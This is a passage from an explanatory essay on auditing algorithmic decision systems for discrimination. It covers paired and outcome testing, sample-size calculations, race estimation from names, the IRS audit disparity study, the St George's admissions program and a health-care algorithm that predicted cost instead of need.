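However, paired inputs show only the effect of what the auditor changes. If the imaginary bank's model ignored names, the bank would pass a test that changed applicants' names but not their addresses. The ten applications exposed the bank because they were real, so race and address varied together as they usually do. Altered inputs can therefore show an auditor what a model responds to, but the auditor also needs real cases to learn whom it turns down.

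Sandvig and colleagues adapted the audit study to online platforms, where outsiders often can't submit a neat pair of applications. Their designs differ mainly in how much the auditor controls:

- **Simulated users.** Programs pose as users, and the auditor gives them different characteristics, such as poverty or HIV status. Because the auditor controls those characteristics, a difference in treatment has a fairly clear cause. But the fake accounts may disturb the system under study, and Sandvig and colleagues thought in 2014 that creating them probably broke US computer fraud law.
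- **Collected outputs.** A program requests pages over and over and saves the results. A journalist used this method to count 76,897 narrow film categories on Netflix. It gives a good picture of what a system publishes, but without random assignment it can't establish why, and it may miss what the system shows only to certain people.
- **Volunteers' data.** Real users report or share what a platform showed them. This captures real experience, but the volunteers may include too few members of the group that the system treats badly, and worse results for poor users could have many causes. Memory is also unreliable, so saved pages are better than survey answers.

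Sandvig and colleagues thought the most promising option was to pay or recruit many people to carry out assigned searches, which combines human users with some of the control of an experiment. They doubted that reading code would achieve much. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did. This is a difficulty for large platforms, though not for a three-line rule list. *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) reports that outside methods have been crucial for detecting harm on social media but don't generalise well.

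### How many decisions an audit needs

Ten applications can expose a model that approves every white applicant and no black ones. Smaller gaps take far more. Suppose a model selects 50% of men and 45% of women. In the two-sample test, a gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 times the expected random variation. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short about half the time through bad luck. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be 0.84 larger on the same scale, or 2.80 times the variation. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is then

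$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times \left[s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)\right]}{(s_1-s_2)^2}$$

With selection rates of 0.50 and 0.45, this is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 men and 1,560 women. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap of 2.5 points would take about four times as many. The total also grows quickly when one group is small:

| Smaller group's share of applicants | Total decisions needed | Decisions about the smaller group |
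|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,120 | 1,560 |
| 20% | 4,860 | 970 |
| 10% | 8,630 | 860 |
| 2% | 39,600 | 790 |

The last column never falls below about 780, however many other applicants there are. The average pymetrics position had 2,404 applicants, so a group that made up a tenth of them would have about 240 members. An auditor looking at that position alone would have a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 9 points or more. Combining positions gives a larger sample but can hide gaps that run in opposite directions.

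Paired inputs need far fewer decisions because the applicants' other differences cancel out. Suppose an auditor submits every application twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Suppose also that only the man's version succeeds in 6% of pairs and only the woman's in 1%, so the gap is again 5 points. By the corresponding calculation, the auditor needs about 220 pairs, or 440 decisions. The method also works for small groups, since the auditor can invent as many applications as necessary.

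Sample size is a recurring problem because systems need retesting after launch. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring, but a small employer might wait years for enough new applicants to repeat the test.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

An auditor can't compare black and white applicants without knowing each applicant's race. US law requires mortgage lenders to record race but generally bars lenders from recording it for other kinds of credit. Regulators have therefore estimated race, most prominently in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that draft insurance rules in Colorado and guidance in New York also allow such estimates.

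The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with where they live. In the simplest case, which divides people only into black and other Americans, the probability that a person is black is

$$\frac{a \times b}{a \times b + (1-a) \times c}$$

Here $a$ is the share of people with that surname who are black, $b$ is the share of all black Americans who live in the person's area, and $c$ is the share of all other Americans who live there. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are black, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 other Americans. The probability that a resident with that surname is black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or about 67%. A later version, BIFSG, adds first names.

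The method assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group, which is false wherever relatives who share a surname live near each other. More importantly, mistakes about race distort the gap that the auditor wants to measure. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of black applicants. If a fifth of the people labelled black are white, and a twentieth of those labelled white are black, the measured rates will be 59% for white applicants and 44% for black applicants, a gap of 15 points instead of 20.

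That calculation treats the mistakes as random, but they usually aren't. The method tends to label black people in wealthy, mostly white areas as white. If lenders approve these people more often than other black applicants, mislabelling them lowers the approval rate of the group labelled black and widens the measured gap. Xin and colleagues cite some studies in which using estimated race exaggerated gaps and others in which it understated them. Their own comparison of car insurance premiums with the self-reported race of North Carolina voters also produced errors in both directions. They stress that such errors can occur even if the method labels most people correctly.

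Derby, Dowd and Mortenson note in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates* that standard statistical software doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating race, so the resulting disparity estimates appear too precise. An auditor who has evidence about the direction of the errors can still learn a good deal by calculating a range for the disparity.

### Black taxpayers and the IRS

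*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to study the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which audits about one tax return in 200 to check its accuracy. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to choose returns. The researchers, mostly from universities but some from the IRS and the Treasury, had data on 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. They also had nearly 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had picked at random and checked almost line by line.

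The team used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was black, then measured the gap in two ways. The first was a weighted average, in which a return with a 70% probability counted as 0.7 of a black taxpayer's return and 0.3 of a non-black taxpayer's. This method understates the gap if the IRS audits black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability. The second fitted a straight line to audit rates against estimated probability, then compared the line's audit rates at 0% and 100%. This method overstates the gap if, within each racial group, people with higher estimated probabilities face more audits for other reasons, such as poverty. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two results.

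To check, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that gave their race. Both conditions held for taxpayers overall. This check matters because a more cautious method that didn't use it couldn't establish which group faced more audits. Voter records from six other states gave similar results, though fewer taxpayers matched.

The weighted average put the IRS audit rate at 1.24% for black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. Black taxpayers were therefore between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Elzayn and colleagues found comparable gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

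The IRS audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low and middle incomes, more than most taxpayers, and black taxpayers claim it more often. This explained only about a fifth of the audit gap in the team's main calculation. Around 70% arose because the IRS audited black claimants more often than other claimants, although that share ranged from 32% to 83% under other reasonable ways of dividing the gap. The IRS also audited black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

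The team then did what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend and reran the selection with different targets. The random audits made this possible, since they showed what people owed whether or not the IRS would have suspected them. In each simulation, the IRS audits 1.45% of claimants, as it did in reality:

| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
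| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reversed when the simulation targeted people who claim credits they aren't entitled to, and its results came close to the real figures. According to public documents, the main IRS program for auditing claimants has the same target. Overclaims often involve a child who doesn't qualify, for instance because the child lived elsewhere for half the year. By the weighted average, about 27% of black claimants' returns had an error of this kind, against 16% of others'. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, and these people were disproportionately not black.

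The target explains only part of the gap among claimants. Even if the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed most, the gap would have been about 1.1 points, but it was nearly 2. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that uneven prediction errors contributed. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check claims, and the certificates of children on black taxpayers' returns were more likely to lack the father's details.

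With a new target, the IRS might also have to audit fewer people at first, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. But Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost. On their figures, the IRS could have reduced the racial gap and found more unpaid tax, so its choice of target is hard to defend as efficient.

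### Causes that tests miss and tests that nobody runs

Critics of outcome testing object that finding a gap doesn't explain what caused it. The tax study partly answers this objection. By training substitute models, the researchers traced most of the problem to a policy choice without having to publish the confidential selection formula. But they had the IRS's training data, and the IRS had described its procedures to some of them. Someone who knew only which taxpayers received audit letters might have found the gap, but would have had little chance of explaining it. Testing outcomes is therefore much more likely to be enough if investigators also get the data and can retrain the model. This leaves open whether they would learn still more from the model's internal workings.

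A test also can't determine which measure of fairness matters. The news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS for unequal false positive rates, and the developer replied that the scores were calibrated. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how the two sides reached opposite verdicts because they used different criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues would reply that software at least makes people face the choice, since an investigator can calculate how much a firm would lose in sales or accuracy by narrowing a gap. That calculation can help a court weigh a firm's excuse, but someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

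A harder objection to answer is that auditors test only what they think of. Kleinberg and colleagues write that with access to the screener "we need never be surprised by its decisions", because anyone can simulate them, but this is true only of the cases someone simulates. An auditor who compares men with women won't notice that a model rejects people with a particular disability, and few employers record disability.

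Testing everything is only a partial answer. An auditor who checks 40 characteristics at the usual threshold should expect about two false alarms even if the model is perfectly fair. A threshold strict enough to make any false alarm unlikely roughly doubles the number of decisions needed for each test. Researchers have begun to automate the search for unsuspected biases, and Vadlamani and colleagues suggest using reports from ordinary users, who sometimes find failures that auditors didn't look for. If the model and its data have been stored, an investigator who receives a complaint in 2026 about a bias nobody suspected in 2024 can rerun the 2024 decisions to check for it, which is impossible with a manager who has since left the firm.

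## The case that opacity is an excuse for choices nobody examined

A bank decides whether to keep its old models and training data, and whether to use a model that people can read. Kroll (2018), a computer scientist, generalizes from choices like these in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, arguing that no system is wholly inscrutable. Kroll contends that people who call a system a black box usually study its inner workings when they should study who chose it, what those people wanted from it and why they thought it was good enough.

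Kroll starts from the fact that people build software for a purpose. Before using it, whoever controls it has to judge that it serves that purpose well enough, and they must have some grounds for that judgment, however informal. Outsiders can examine those grounds without following every calculation. If the grounds are inadequate, Kroll would call using the system malpractice.

Online advertising is one of his examples. An advertising company can rarely say why a particular person saw a particular advert. It still spends heavily on the system because it measures clicks and profits and likes the results. The company therefore understands its system in the respects it cares about. If it can't say whether men see more adverts for well-paid jobs than women do, that is probably because it never measured this.

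Kroll thinks opacity comes from differences in power. Even if the software were simple, the people who run it would have design documents and test results that a rejected applicant doesn't. As de Laat recounts, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had warned two decades before Kroll about the related habit of blaming the computer when things go wrong. She also warned that so many people work on a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

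Burrell's point that even experts can fail to understand complex systems seems to count against Kroll. He replies that aircraft software is complex too, yet its makers give strong guarantees about it. They support these guarantees with assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. But aircraft engineers begin with properties that must always hold, such as that moving a cockpit control always moves the right part of the wing. Such a property is much harder to write down for fair lending, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Kroll accepts that turning values into engineering requirements is an unsolved problem.

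His claim that a system's controllers always judge it fit for use is also in tension with his claim that people too often apply machine learning to data without considering what the results should capture. In those cases, the controllers may have no grounds for their judgment worth disclosing. If so, we can use his argument to assign blame, but it doesn't help anyone understand the system.

Kroll wants companies to disclose who set a system's requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they know the system works. He sees little value in an individual right to explanation, partly because explaining single decisions doesn't show how a system treats groups. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* gives a good reason to want both disclosure and explanation. People need to understand a decision to contest it, and their complaints alert others to faults. Design documents alone would not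 have helped Glenn Rodríguez show that he was denied parole because of a wrong entry.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Kroll had already worked on how the owner of a secret system could prove a claim about it. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that publishing a program's source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding its owner to account.

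Disclosing the code isn't sufficient because, with machine learning, the code may show only how the system learns and not the rule it learned. Even if a bank published the rule as well, an applicant could wonder whether the bank had applied it to her. Random choices make this harder to check. An official who runs a lottery on a computer can rerun it until a friend wins, and the code won't reveal the reruns.

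Publication isn't necessary because cryptography allows an organisation to prove certain facts about a rule while keeping the rule secret. Kroll and colleagues want it to prove what they call procedural regularity, which means that it fixed its rule before it knew who would apply and then used the same rule for everyone. The imaginary bank could do this in four steps:

1. Before it takes applications, the bank puts the file containing its rule, along with a long random number (the key), through a function that produces a short string of characters. It publishes the string, which is known as a commitment and works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the bank can't find a different rule that fits it.
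2. For each applicant, the bank publishes similar commitments to the data it used and the decision it reached.
3. The bank publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision. Anyone can check the proof without opening the envelopes.
4. If an applicant sues, a court can order the bank to hand over the rule, the data and the keys, and can check that they match what the bank published.

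The key prevents outsiders from guessing the rule. Without it, someone could discover a simple rule, such as a minimum credit score, by running every plausible minimum through the function and seeing which one produced the published string.

A simple game shows how the third step can work. A woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours without revealing which is red. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he has excellent evidence that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Proofs about software use far more elaborate mathematics, but someone making a false claim would also almost certainly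 fail.

Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the US State Department's lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government picks favourites, and winners can face reprisals from people who see a visa as a sign of secret collaboration. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results. Publishing the code wouldn't settle doubts, since the program drew random numbers that nobody could reproduce, and publishing the applications would violate people's privacy. Under the proposal, the department would commit to its code and to the applications, and would generate the whole draw from one starting number that it couldn't control, chosen for instance at a public ceremony. An overseer could then replay the draw exactly. Officials could still enter invented applicants and give the winning places to their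 friends. Kroll and colleagues say that preventing this is harder and requires methods from secure electronic voting.

A lottery suits this treatment because Congress has already set the rule, and people doubt whether officials follow it. In lending, people dispute the rule itself. Even if the imaginary bank proved that it scored every applicant by the same formula, black applicants would still lose loans because of old addresses.

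Kroll and colleagues say that software can match its specification perfectly and still carry out a bad policy. Their method can also prove more specific facts, such as that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender had been reversed. But someone has to choose which facts to prove, and a bank that thinks withholding race is enough to make its decisions fair will choose to prove that.

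### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a medical school in London, used a program that copied its staff's prejudices. The program applied one rule consistently, so the school could have passed a test of procedural regularity while it discriminated.

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wrote the program in the 1970s to save time and make selection more consistent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants to interview, and adjusted the program until its gradings correlated 90–95% with theirs. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The official investigation led to the Commission for Racial Equality's *Medical school admissions* (1988). *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, discussed the findings. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted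 that the allegations were true (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988).

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points and that being a woman worsened it by three on average. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their race or sex. The school made offers to roughly 70% of the people it interviewed. If those 60 would have done as well as the rest, they lost about 40 offers a year because of the program.

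Anyone with access to the program could see the effect of these penalties. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, found them. In November 1986 he passed the open door of an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and noticed questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. When the same applicant was entered as a non-white woman, the score was 37. High scores were bad, so the man would get an interview and the woman wouldn't. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that the Commission found. Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission.

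Several people had known, or could have known, long before that. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum reports that an internal review later noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, and that Franglen assured the committee these rules would make only a marginal difference. Evans raised concerns in 1984. His manager told him to keep them confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", in the words of an internal memo that Collier quotes. Collier wrote several letters to the dean about how the school selected students, and the dean told him in a corridor that he wouldn't understand the computer program.

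*Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that the school said it had no idea the program took account of race and that nobody had raised the point in reviews. Collier was a party to the dispute and wrote 34 years later, so his account deserves some caution. But the memo contradicts the school's denial, at least for one manager. The Commission's criticism also fits Collier's account. The Commission found that many staff did not know what the program contained and that those who did know failed to report the bias.

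Secrecy kept applicants and Collier from finding out what the program did, and neglect explains most of the rest. Complexity played no part, although the dean used it as an excuse. The case therefore supports Kroll. It also challenges the expectation that readable models will prevent discrimination, because the penalties stayed even though some of the staff knew what the program did.

The St George's case is also a problem for outcome testing, because the obvious test, counting students, would have made the school look unusually open. The discrimination showed only in who got an interview. About 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge explains that many applicants whom the program had marked down got good exam results and entered through clearing, which British universities use to fill places still empty late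 in the summer. This was how 37% of non-white students got in, compared with 11% of white students.

In 1979 the school tested its program by having staff grade the same applications as the computer, and administrators took the close match as proof that the program could replace the staff. This was the wrong test because the staff were biased, so a close match meant that the program had copied their bias accurately.

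Franglen wrote his rules by hand, which limits the comparison with current systems. A neural network trained on the same files would contain no line about surnames for a committee to find. Collier's experiment would still work if the network took race and sex as separate inputs, but not if it inferred them from an applicant's personal statement, because there would be no input to switch. The school would then have to compare interview rates by race, and the Commission recommended adding a question about race to the national application form. It also recommended that no one have sole responsibility for any stage of selection and that everyone involved find out what the program contains.

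### Justifying the decision to automate

Franglen's colleagues asked whether the program matched the selection panel, when they might have asked whether anyone should copy the panel at all. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, argues that an organisation should have to justify using an automated system for a particular purpose before anyone considers other questions of fairness. For example, making facial analysis equally accurate for all races does not answer people who fear that the authorities will use it to oppress them. The chapter warns that many firms find it fairly easy to equalise decisions between groups without addressing such objections.

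The chapter borrows a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because someone applied the rules inconsistently, or because there is no good reason for the rules. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is consistent but still arbitrary. He could publish cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for every selection, and they would all be valid.

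Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also answer the objection that human judges are opaque too. They say that software mostly replaces bureaucracies, which have written procedures and ways to appeal, and that societies adopted these protections because individual officials are biased and opaque. Automation can remove these protections. In one system for deciding who qualified for a state-funded carer, a form asked whether the person had any foot problems. An assessor answered no for one applicant because that person was an amputee. An official who met the applicant could have seen that the answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the software had no field for recording this.

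Governments often have a legal duty to show a rational basis for their rules, but private companies generally don't. The chapter argues that when the stakes are high, companies still owe good reasons to the people affected, out of respect for them. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan apply this demand for justification to algorithms that optimise predictive accuracy. By that standard, a lender couldn't justify its model merely by showing that it predicts defaults well.

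Some researchers have tried to turn the demand into a procedure. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) draw on the social-science idea of validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. They propose questions for a team to discuss and answer on the record when deciding whether to build a predictive tool. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) is more demanding and requires whoever provides a tool to seek out as many and as varied counterarguments as possible, the opposite of what the manager did in telling Evans to keep quiet.

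It seems right to ask for a justification, but leaving decisions to people needs one too. Scrapping the program at St George's would not by itself have ended the discrimination, because the panel it replaced had made nearly the same choices. IEEE Spectrum describes discrimination as rampant in British universities at the time, and says St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into a program. An organisation that refuses to automate may keep a process that is just as unfair and, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue, harder to expose.

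### Possible biases and actual ones

Designers can fairly object that knowing a kind of bias is possible doesn't tell them where it will appear. A lending model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs of inputs, and any pair might reveal an applicant's race. Kroll and his co-authors conceded in 2017 that it can be hard to predict the effects of rules that a machine derives from data. It would be wrong to treat every bias in such a model as its designers' choice, as the penalty on foreign names was for someone at St George's.

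Kroll replies that doctors often can't foresee how a treatment will turn out, but they must still meet a standard of care. He writes that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". If designers don't know where a bias will appear, they have a reason to test for it. The law already names the main groups to compare, and comparing approval rates by race can reveal a gap whatever its cause. The lender therefore doesn't have to guess which of the 19,900 pairs will cause trouble.

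Designers can also ask people who are likely to notice problems the designers would miss. Kroll notes that activists and journalism scholars may have found it much easier than programmers to foresee fake news on social media. St George's had people on its staff who were likely to notice discrimination in admissions. By the time Collier saw the program, he and Burke had published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. If the school had shown either of them the program in 1982, it would probably have learned of the problem right away.

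A duty to test doesn't make designers responsible for everything that goes wrong. Kroll counts a bad outcome as malpractice only if more responsible behaviour could have avoided it, and he admitted in 2018 that hardly anyone had worked out what counts as sufficiently responsible. St George's would fail any plausible standard. A lender is harder to condemn, at least the first time, if it checks its approval rates by race and sex before launch and every year afterwards, and then learns from a complaint that its online form marks down blind applicants for typing slowly.

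## Could designers foresee unfairness from data, proxies and targets?

Whether a designer was careless to miss a bias depends a good deal on where the bias came from. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), presented to the EEOC, describes how discrimination can enter at each step of building a hiring model. Designers choose a target, collect past cases for training, decide how much detail to record about each person, and let the algorithm find whichever inputs predict the target. Nobody has to intend any harm, so the source of the discrimination can be unusually hard to find. But Barocas and Selbst also say that designers can avoid these effects only by predicting them at the outset, which assumes that at least some are predictable.

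### Proxies

Suppose a lender's model refuses every application from one district, where 70% of group A and 20% of group B live. The lender can approve at most 30% of A and 80% of B, although the model never receives anyone's group. If it approves the same share of both groups everywhere else, the impact ratio is 30/80, or 0.375, whatever that share is. That is less than half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. As at the imaginary bank, withholding race doesn't help, and withholding the district may not help much either if the remaining inputs reveal where people live.

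At least one company foresaw this kind of problem and acted on it. Evolv sold software that estimated which employees were likely to quit, and it found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. According to Barocas and Selbst, Evolv knew that segregated housing could make distance a close match for race, so it dropped the input, though other companies kept using it.

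Those companies may have made no statistical mistake. Barocas and Selbst point out that some models discriminate because they are inaccurate, and others because they are, in a sense, too accurate. If people with long commutes quit sooner, a model that uses distance correctly reflects an unequal housing market, and an employer has a fair chance of defending it as job-related. There is no obvious rule for how closely an input must track race before it becomes unacceptable. A designer who foresees a proxy must therefore still decide whether to use it.

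Many lenders already look for proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), whose author works for the lender Upstart, cites research showing that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs, although regulators have given them little concrete guidance. The statistics lenders use can miss a proxy because these measures average over all applicants. For example, among 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them from a minority, an input might equal 1 for 50 members of the minority and 0 for everyone else. Its correlation with minority membership would be only about 0.21, yet a value of 1 would identify a member with certainty, and a flexible model could treat those 50 people differently.

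Sharma's test instead finds the most revealing value, or range of values, of each input and compares how common it is inside and outside the group. For the district above, the ratio is 70% to 20%, or 3.5. A lender would flag the district if its limit were 3, but not if it were 5. A ratio limit treats groups of different sizes more evenly than a fixed percentage does. If a lender flagged an input only when at least 95% of the people with some value belonged to the group, the ratio would have to reach 19 for a group that makes up half of all applicants and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

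A lender that finds a proxy doesn't always have to discard it. For example, the length of someone's credit history can reveal their age, but Sharma suggests that a lender could trim the figure so that it no longer does, while keeping some of its predictive value.

However, the test examines inputs one at a time, so two inputs that reveal race only in combination could go undetected. The lender also needs to know or estimate each person's group. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a formal version of this point, that no input qualifies as a proxy if the background knowledge about the inputs does not include the protected attribute.

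### A target that predicts cost instead of need

A bad target is easier to overlook than a proxy, because a model can predict it accurately for every group and still be unfair. The best-documented example comes from American health care, where many health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places in these programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to select patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

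*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used tools. The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its program and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

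The sample consisted of 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them and the patients' medical records, so they could compare the health of black and white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

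The team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software's cost predictions were about right for both races. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat black patients.

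The team then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and gave each a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
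| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients, and the patients the new model selected were sicker and somewhat less expensive. None of the models brought the share close to the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict. Doctors corrected very little of this gap, since black patients made up 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

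The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The manufacturer could reasonably defend its original choice to predict cost. The programs existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Comparing predicted with actual costs by race would have shown almost nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check.

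But researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, as Obermeyer and colleagues note. Anyone who considered that fact alongside the choice of target could have predicted the direction of the bias, though not its size. Comparing the health of patients with the same score would have shown its size. The manufacturer made this comparison on its own data after outsiders pointed out the problem, so it evidently had the records it needed.

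Newer methods make such checks easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes one that identified the least biased of the same three targets using data from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of what was available. But the researchers already knew which target had caused the bias, so this was an easier test than finding a biased target that nobody suspects.

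*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a more general test for use before launch. A model passes if it predicts legitimate outcomes significantly better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. An admissions model passed for gender but not for race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, since models also fail when the evidence is unclear, but it gives designers a reason to reconsider the target.

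Coston's test would probably not have caught the health-care problem, though. The average black patient was at the 52nd percentile of scores and the average white patient at the 50th, so one could infer very little about a patient's race from the score. The test might do better with a model whose scores differ sharply between groups. Coston also describes a case in which knowledge of the subject would have helped more than statistics. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud, but the target it used was inaccurate claims, which include honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors varied systematically with attributes such as age and disability.

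### Unrepresentative data

Even a well-chosen target is of limited use if the training data contain too few people from some group. Suppose a firm wants to predict who will do well in a job, using a model that can take only one input. A certificate predicts correctly for 80% of younger workers and 50% of older ones. Years of experience predict correctly for 60% of younger workers and 90% of older ones.

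| Workers in the records | Correct using the certificate | Correct using experience |
|---|---|---|
| 900 younger, 100 older | 770 | 630 |
| 500 younger, 500 older | 650 | 750 |

With the first set of records, training selects the certificate, and the model's predictions for older workers are no better than chance. The firm sees overall accuracy of 77% and may be satisfied. Barocas and Selbst give a similar example, in which the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger ones who do.

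Data with too little detail about each person can have the same effect as data on too few people. Employers give a lot of weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may indicate little about skill. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often, so employers judge them less accurately and overlook more good candidates among them. Barocas and Selbst note that better information is available, but it costs more than reading a university's name on a résumé.

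COMPAS, the risk score used in Broward County, fits women badly. They made up about a fifth of the defendants in ProPublica's main sample. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica's study, found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. ProPublica didn't establish the cause, and a shortage of women in the data behind the score is only one possible explanation. But the developer, Northpointe, is very unlikely to have been surprised by the difference, because it offered a separate test for women, which Broward County didn't use.

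*The Biased Algorithm* (2019) raises the same concern about ethnic minorities, since risk tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for others. A designer can count the members of each group in the training data in minutes. To find out whether having few members of a group does harm, the designer has to calculate accuracy separately for each group, which requires enough members to test.

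### Biased labels

A label is the recorded answer for a past case, such as whether a manager rated an employee as good. Suppose 60% of the men and 60% of the women at a firm are good at their jobs, but managers rate a third of the good women as poor. The records will then show 60% of the men and 40% of the women as good, and a model that can tell men from women will learn the difference. If the firm tests the model against the same records, its predictions will look correct for both sexes. Collecting more ratings from the same managers will make the false gap look better established. St George's made the mistake of testing its admissions program against the judgment of its own staff.

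Designers have had plenty of warning about biased labels. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC in 2015 that a computer might learn to reject graduates of women's colleges if an employer had always done so. As Coston recounts, journalists reported in 2018 that a recruiting algorithm at Amazon had penalised applicants from women's colleges.

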